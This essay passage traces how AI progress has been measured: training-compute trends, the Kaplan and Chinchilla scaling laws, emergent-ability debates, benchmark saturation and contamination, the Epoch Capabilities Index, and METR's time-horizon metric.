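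In 2016 and 2017, new methods relaxed those limits for some tasks. One was neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs to find a good one. Google's version trained 12,800 small networks, many of which could train at the same time because they did not need each other's results at every step. Faster connections between chips and specialised chips such as Google's TPUs also helped.

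The architecture search ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days, compared with two GPUs for about five and a half days for AlexNet. That is 400 times as many chips running for five times as long. OpenAI's estimate implies that each chip was less than three times as fast as AlexNet's, so almost all of the roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute came from using more hardware for longer. Amodei and Hernandez likewise attributed the overall trend partly to better chips but mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

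The comparison with Moore's law is a little misleading, because Moore's law concerns what manufacturers can put on one chip, while training compute also depends on how many chips a company buys.

### The addendum of 2019

In November 2019, OpenAI added older systems to "AI and Compute", going back to the perceptron, an early neural network that it dated to 1959. It also added TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. Training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, before the 3.4-month trend began. At the older rate, the 18.2 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years.

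The older estimates are less certain because many of the papers left out details of the computers and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. This matters little over 53 years, since a tenfold error adds or removes about three doublings out of 26.

OpenAI also noticed that the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI collapsed, barely show up in training compute. But it counted only systems that learn, so it left out expert systems, which were built from hand-written rules and attracted much of the investment in those decades.

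Hernandez credited the break in 2012 to AlexNet, which convinced people that neural networks would have commercial uses. Compute could then grow faster than the number of researchers, because training a researcher takes years, while plenty of GPUs already in gaming machines and cloud data centres could be switched to AI. On this account, the growth was partly a one-time catch-up as existing chips moved into AI.

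### Garfinkel's reinterpretation

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018. They expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But the largest training runs still used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

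Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same data could support expectations of slower progress. He pointed out that people had already seen what AI achieved between 2012 and 2018. If they now learned that it had taken far more compute than they had assumed, they should conclude that each increase in compute had produced less progress than they had thought.

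Suppose, for illustration, that AI advanced by 10 units between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and that compute alone was responsible. Someone who believed that compute had grown 7-fold, or 2.8 doublings, would credit each doubling with about 3.6 units. With 18.2 doublings, each accounts for only 0.55 units. If compute then went back to doubling every two years, progress would fall from about 2 units a year to less than 0.3.

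Garfinkel also argued that faster growth is harder to sustain. Carey had calculated that rising costs would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress should slow soon, barring other major changes, and AI's capabilities by that time should be underwhelming. Garfinkel regarded this as the default interpretation because people apply it to other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, nobody concludes from the spending that breakthroughs are near.

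Garfinkel conceded that if there is an amount of compute at which machines become able to do most of what people do, faster growth brings that point closer, however disappointing the returns have been so far. Anyone making this argument would have to estimate the amount from other evidence, such as comparisons with the brain, show that compute will reach it before growth stops, and show that suitable algorithms would follow quickly. He doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing.

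*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, put the disagreement into a formula:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

If compute is higher than people thought, either capability is also higher or algorithms are worse. Which estimate to revise depends on how precisely people can observe capability. The post granted that people should by default lower their estimate of the algorithms, but argued that forecasts could still rest on how close compute was to the brain's. One commenter replied that forecasters who extrapolate from what AI systems can do, and who hadn't known how fast compute was growing, should move their dates later. The same data can therefore reasonably lead people who forecast from a compute target to expect earlier dates and people who forecast from observed progress to expect later ones.

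Hernandez himself did not claim much more than this. He told Koehler and colleagues that the result had moved him modestly towards expecting faster progress, but that the conclusion was not obvious and depended on one's prior beliefs. He thought human brains were mostly scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with perhaps four times the compute, though he acknowledged that others dispute this. He reasoned that if a fourfold increase could make that much difference, a tenfold one might also carry AI past some important point.

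Garfinkel's reasoning is stronger. The OpenAI data contain no measure of output, so they cannot show that more compute will bring proportionally more capability, and steep growth in an input is as much a sign of expense as of success. His forecast has held up only in part. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that the trend implied a model of 20,000 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 used 3,640, which put it about eight months behind the trend. The shortfall is much larger when measured from AlphaGo Zero, because compute had only doubled since then, while the trend implied about nine doublings.

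Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel expected, but progress did not become underwhelming. GPT-3 and the models that later reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad came after the slowdown. Compute kept rising, and researchers found better ways to use it. This counts against both Garfinkel's forecast of underwhelming progress and treating the 3.4-month doubling time as the speed of AI progress.

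### Congress, the press and the AI Index

In June 2018, weeks after the figure was published, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman cited it to the technology press, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) reported, and to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he put it under a heading about why artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive sooner than people commonly expected. By AGI he meant systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He expected breakthroughs to continue at the same rate or speed up, but said that nobody yet knew whether more compute would be enough for AGI and that too much confidence either way was unwise.

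Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman expected faster progress than the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. According to IPWatchdog (2018), Brockman cited the 3.5-month doubling time and the 300,000-fold increase. He was using growth in compute, an input, to answer a question about how fast the technology was developing. He also said the increase took six years, as many later accounts did, although the systems on the chart span little more than five. Doubling every 3.4 months for six years would have produced a more than 2 million-fold increase.

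A year later OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, used the figure before the same House committee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) inferred that AI might progress faster than people's intuitions suggest, because people are bad at imagining what a 300,000-fold increase means. Compute did grow faster than intuition suggests, but that growth doesn't show how much better the resulting systems are. Clark also inferred that weaknesses in AI systems could grow along with the compute, and that failures that look harmless at small scale could do more damage in larger systems. He noted that the trend reflected heavy spending, so economic forces could change it.

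The addendum brought a second round of attention, including Hao (2019), *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster*, in MIT Technology Review. The "seven times" in the headline is the ratio between a 24-month and a 3.4-month doubling time. The "now" was out of date, since OpenAI had added only systems from before 2012 and the most recent systems in its data were still from 2017.

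Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI, repeated both doubling times that year. *60 years of AI compute Moores law* (2019), a blog post, quotes the Index's claim that before 2012 "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law". OpenAI had found that the compute used to produce the results tracked Moore's Law, not the results themselves. The quoted passage also gives an increase of about 10 million-fold since 2012. OpenAI had measured a 300,000-fold increase, and reaching 10 million requires extending the 3.4-month trend into 2019.

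OpenAI's advice in the addendum was more modest than much of this coverage. It asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming too expensive for universities. Hernandez thought this was a much clearer lesson than anything the trend implied about the arrival of advanced AI. Academics can't check companies' results if they can't afford to run the same experiments, and he compared this to private firms owning all the particle accelerators.

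Lohn and Musser, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, later used the same trend to argue against relying on compute. They expected growth at the old rate to become unaffordable within a few years at most, and advised the US government to invest in talented researchers and better algorithms rather than just try to outspend its rivals on computing power.

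## Scaling laws make compute a predictor of loss (2020–2023)

OpenAI's 2018 chart plotted compute against dates but did not show what the compute had achieved. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, connected compute to a measure of language model performance: loss falls as a power of training compute. A developer could therefore estimate a large model's loss before training it. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

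### Kaplan's law

The formula for compute is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss on unseen text, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 at ten. Perplexity falls from about 14 to about 11, equivalent to reducing the number of equally likely choices for the next token from 14 to 11.

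Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Even the 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would not quite halve it.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to runs spanning eight orders of magnitude in compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The law holds only if the developer has enough data, picks the best model size for the available compute, and keeps the batches small enough. If either the model or the dataset stops growing, extra compute reduces loss less and less.

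Many other features of the model hardly mattered. When the team varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss barely changed. Compute became a far more credible indicator than it had been in 2018, because one number now accounted for most of the differences in loss among models of the same general design. That number did not account for differences between all designs, because LSTMs, an older kind of network, fell behind transformers at predicting tokens late in a passage.

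Nobody had derived the law from theory. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it was hard to tell when to trust the law. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between settings.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 as tests

The first large public test came four months later with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots the loss of eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, along with six much smaller ones. The power law continued for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the original fit, with only small deviations. Several people worked on both papers, so the test was not independent.

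The law could not continue forever, because text is never fully predictable and the loss has to level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed a contradiction in their results, since their recommended training runs added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually drop below the minimum that amount of data allowed. They expected the law to fail by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, trained with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, came close to that point without clearly departing from the trend.

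OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more demanding test. OpenAI fitted the formula

L = aC^b + c

to small models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4. The exponent b is negative, and c is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The small runs used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss came out very close to the predicted value. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

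This is strong evidence that compute predicts loss, at least for a developer that keeps its methods fixed. Predicting loss was also useful in practice, because a company can't tune a run of that size by trial and error. Outsiders gained much less, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because the numbers depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens.

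### Equal compute, unequal loss

Kaplan's law assumes that developers divide compute well between parameters and data, but by 2022 it was clear that most had not. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

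In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found a different rule. Parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

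| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | LAMBADA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 77.4% | 74.9% |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On both benchmarks, Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that had used nearly 50% more compute. Gopher did no better than GPT-3 despite using over 50% more compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

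Hoffmann and colleagues explained the difference with a formula that has separate terms for parameters and data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. For Gopher, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25, which makes a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, they are 0.08 and 0.16, and the total is about 1.94. Gopher was already so large that more parameters could hardly have helped. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only have matched Chinchilla.

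These decimals are only illustrative. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and found that the published constants fit it poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues also reached the rule of equal growth by two methods that do not use the formula, so the rule does not depend on those constants alone. The comparison with Gopher was not fully controlled, because Chinchilla had a better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. But the team also compared two smaller models, each trained with 10^21 FLOP and matching settings. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size their rule recommended, reached a lower loss than the model with 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan recommended.

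The two laws also have different exponents for how fast loss falls with compute, about 0.05 in Kaplan's and about 0.15 in Chinchilla's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that the larger exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. From Chinchilla's level, ten times the compute would cut that part by about 30%, but the total loss by only about 4%. Kaplan's figure of 11% for the same increase is therefore a fair description of the smaller runs he and his colleagues studied, but too optimistic for models closer to the floor.

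### Why the earlier rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens, and took the losses partway through as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at that point, so the losses were worse than short runs with schedules matched to their length would have achieved. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the best model size follows a slightly different trend at small scales than at large ones.

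Later work pointed to causes other than the learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up and got nearly the same result. According to the literature survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, experiments then closed the gap by correcting how Kaplan's team counted operations, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and how it set the optimiser for models of different sizes.

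The second correction concerns warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters should finish training after 1.4 billion tokens, before that warm-up has ended.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can process. These make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the trend.

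The finding that loss falls smoothly with compute still held, but a compute figure gives only the loss a developer could reach with a good split between parameters and tokens, and the actual loss may be worse. Moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's improves a model without more compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts it as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The best split may still be unknown. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both laws, and at the scale of the largest models its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100.

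### From loss to abilities

People often combined the claim that compute predicts loss with the claim that loss predicts what a model can do. The evidence for the first claim is much better. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability, just as the steady growth of an economy does not show which new technologies are behind it.

Loss is, on average, a good guide to benchmark scores. GPT-3's mean score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, regardless of size. This makes loss a better indicator than compute, since two models with equal compute can have different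 losses. But all these models shared the same mixture of text, way of dividing it into tokens and basic design. Models from rival companies rarely do.

OpenAI also tried to predict a specific ability, programming, before GPT-4 finished training. It extrapolated GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

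The method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a success rate of zero. It therefore works worst for abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict. Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

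### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models performed at chance level and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same set of arithmetic problems, so the amount of compute at which the ability appeared varied between model families.

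On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design or its training objective was to blame. Chinchilla failed too. Then Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, succeeded with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's developers had studied their model closely and still misread its failure.

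In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero at first and then climbs sharply, from 3% when p is 0.5 to 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9.

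They tested this on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

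Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still at chance, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would start to rise. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar objection to partial credit. On a task in which models unscramble words, partial-credit scores correlated poorly with the number of exactly correct answers, which is what people usually care about.

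Some jumps also appear on continuous measures. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models stayed at chance on MMLU and on school mathematics problems until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU, the same threshold appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into separate clusters. For such an ability, two runs with the same compute can end differently, so compute can at best predict the odds of success.

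Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that scoring rules exaggerate many jumps, and their arithmetic tests are convincing. But a smooth underlying curve helps a forecaster only if it can be used to reliably predict the score that matters. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper also led by Schaeffer, explains why this is difficult for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. It picks that answer if the three wrong ones get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but picks a wrong one if they get 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so predicting the score also requires predicting how the model will divide the rest of the probability among the wrong answers.

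## Why forecasters distrusted benchmarks

Forecasters ultimately care about what models can do, which benchmarks measure, and a model's loss is an unreliable guide to its benchmark scores. They still didn't rely on the scores alone, because benchmarks have several faults as measures of progress over many years, and compute avoids most of them.

### Benchmarks run out

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, and it stops separating the best models well before that. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses published results from 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing. It traces the record score on each benchmark over time and uses a clustering program to sort 1,079 of these curves by shape. In 460 cases the record rose steadily. In 378 it came close to its final level early and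 then hardly moved. In the other 241 it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

When benchmark scores level off early, the benchmark may be saturated, progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest. The curve looks the same in each case, so a forecaster can't tell from a flat line whether AI has stopped improving or the test has become too easy. Late jumps in scores are also hard to predict, because anyone who extended the flat part of the curve would have missed them.

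Training compute, as a measure, has no maximum value. A company that has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP can train the next with 10^27, and the second figure is as informative as the first.

### No common scale

The same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. A model can be expected to score 50% by guessing on a test with two possible answers, but 50% would be a remarkable result for most people on FrontierMath, a set of 350 problems in advanced mathematics. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that specialists might need hours or days for many of these problems. The highest possible score also varies, since mislabelled answers may make 100% impossible. Nobody has worked out a sensible floor or ceiling for most benchmarks.

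Ott and colleagues got round this by measuring each new record as a share of all the improvement on its benchmark:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

This measure gives the same result, two steps of 0.5, for a benchmark on which the record went from 50% to 55% and then 60% as for one on which it went from 10% to 50% and then 90%. It shows when progress on a task happened, but not how much.

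Most benchmarks also have short histories. Only 51% of those that Ott and colleagues collected had results from three or more dates, and the number of benchmarks in their data started to rise only in 2013. By contrast, OpenAI could put a perceptron from 1959 and AlphaGo Zero on the same compute chart, even though no test exists that could have been used on both.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

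OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it about 18 months later, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for stopping. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from an issue reported in a public Python project, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Before the release, engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older version and threw out the bad ones.

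The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why progress was so slow, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

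The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower across the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems were flawed, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the leading model had almost reached that.

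Some models had been trained on benchmark material, because much of it was public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used information about a later version of the software to identify a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task, and Gemini once did so from the problem's ID alone.

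OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon had to audit that too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Since the leading model passed 80.3% of the tasks, at least about 10% of all tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some tests were too strict and others loose enough to pass incomplete fixes, so the errors could push scores up or down.

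Leaked answers and faulty tests make no difference to a count of operations.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score on purpose by training for the test. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with a reward, and any test that a program can grade provides one, so the benchmarks that are cheapest to run are also among the easiest to train for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, benchmarks make these models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

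A developer could inflate its training compute too, by running a wasteful training job, but it would have to pay for the extra computation. Developers also had little reason to care about the exact figure before lawmakers imposed requirements on large training runs.

### No score that means "human-level"

Even with a perfect benchmark, forecasters would have to decide which score matters. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT where Epoch AI tried to find the human level on the benchmark. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than the eight teams did between them, so whether it had reached human level depends on whether the standard is the average team or all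 the teams combined.

Transformative AI is even harder to define by a benchmark score, because the term describes AI's effect on the world. Compute did offer forecasters a target, the computing power of the human brain. But this target was the weakest of compute's advantages, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely and a machine that matches it still needs suitable software.

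### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. At the time, the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, according to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, and the result was 50.3%. They expected the best score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

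Percentages can make a forecasting error look bigger or smaller than it was, so it helps to convert them to odds. On MATH, forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double in a year, but the odds rose 13-fold.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed his own forecasts along with other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he had joined a forecasting panel and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that date.

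Todd gave two main explanations. He hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the step from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12% will expect far too little progress.

Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Part of the gap between 32% and 94% may come from these corrections.

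Some forecasts were accurate. In Steinhardt's next round, the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023 both fell near the middle of his own predictions.

These failures show that people are bad at extrapolating scores, but they are weaker evidence for using compute instead. A forecaster who knew in 2021 exactly how much compute the best model of 2022 would use still couldn't have worked out its MATH score without a formula connecting the two.

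### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to fix the flaws of benchmarks while still using them. It gives each model a single score fitted from its results on many tests, 41 by mid-2026. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and published it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

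expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises with capability.

Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and the difficulty of the easier one is set at 100. Of three models, Model A took only the easy test, Model C only the hard one, and Model B both.

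| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken | 110 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 130 |

By the formula, Model B's 88% on the easy test puts it 20 points above that test, at 120. Its 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below that one, so the hard test's difficulty is 130. Model A's 73% on the easy test gives it a score of 110, and Model C's 50% on the hard test gives it 130. Model C is therefore 20 points ahead of Model A, although its percentage is lower and the two have no test in common. Epoch AI does this calculation for all models and benchmarks at once and estimates the slopes from the same data.

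The slopes differ a good deal in practice. Epoch's benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI saturates much sooner.

The ECI solves the problem of a common scale fairly well. It also uses no information about compute or release dates, so researchers can use it to test whether capability follows compute. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and the ECI showed a similar doubling of pace. A single benchmark that saturated partway through would make that comparison hard. Outsiders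 can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The ECI has no maximum, but it depends on people writing harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored 95% on everything would get no rating. Leaked answers and training for the test also affect the index. Epoch acknowledges this, and runs some benchmarks itself so that it doesn't rely only on the scores that companies choose to publish.

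A single number also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall ECI suggests. The points also have no meaning by themselves. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the index doesn't show what a model scoring 180 could do.

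### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, does have a unit that people understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets such a figure from 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's value. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve:

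log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human minutes)

If a is 3 and b is 0.5, for example, the log-odds are zero (a 50% chance) when log₂ of the time is 6, so the time horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same model's 80% time horizon is only about 9 minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

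The time people take on a task is an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for 26 models and compared it with the time people took. For tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the two were hardly related. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Human time still predicted difficulty well across the full set of tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the overall exponential trend.

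A time horizon of several hours applies to software and similar work, and may be wildly wrong for other jobs. On tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, according to a note by METR (2026) on the method's limits.

### Measuring the strongest models

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it fails half the time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but a set of tasks can't be used to measure it if the model hardly ever fails them.

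Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of work. Having two specialists each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, even if nobody failed, and models might master the tasks before the timing was finished.

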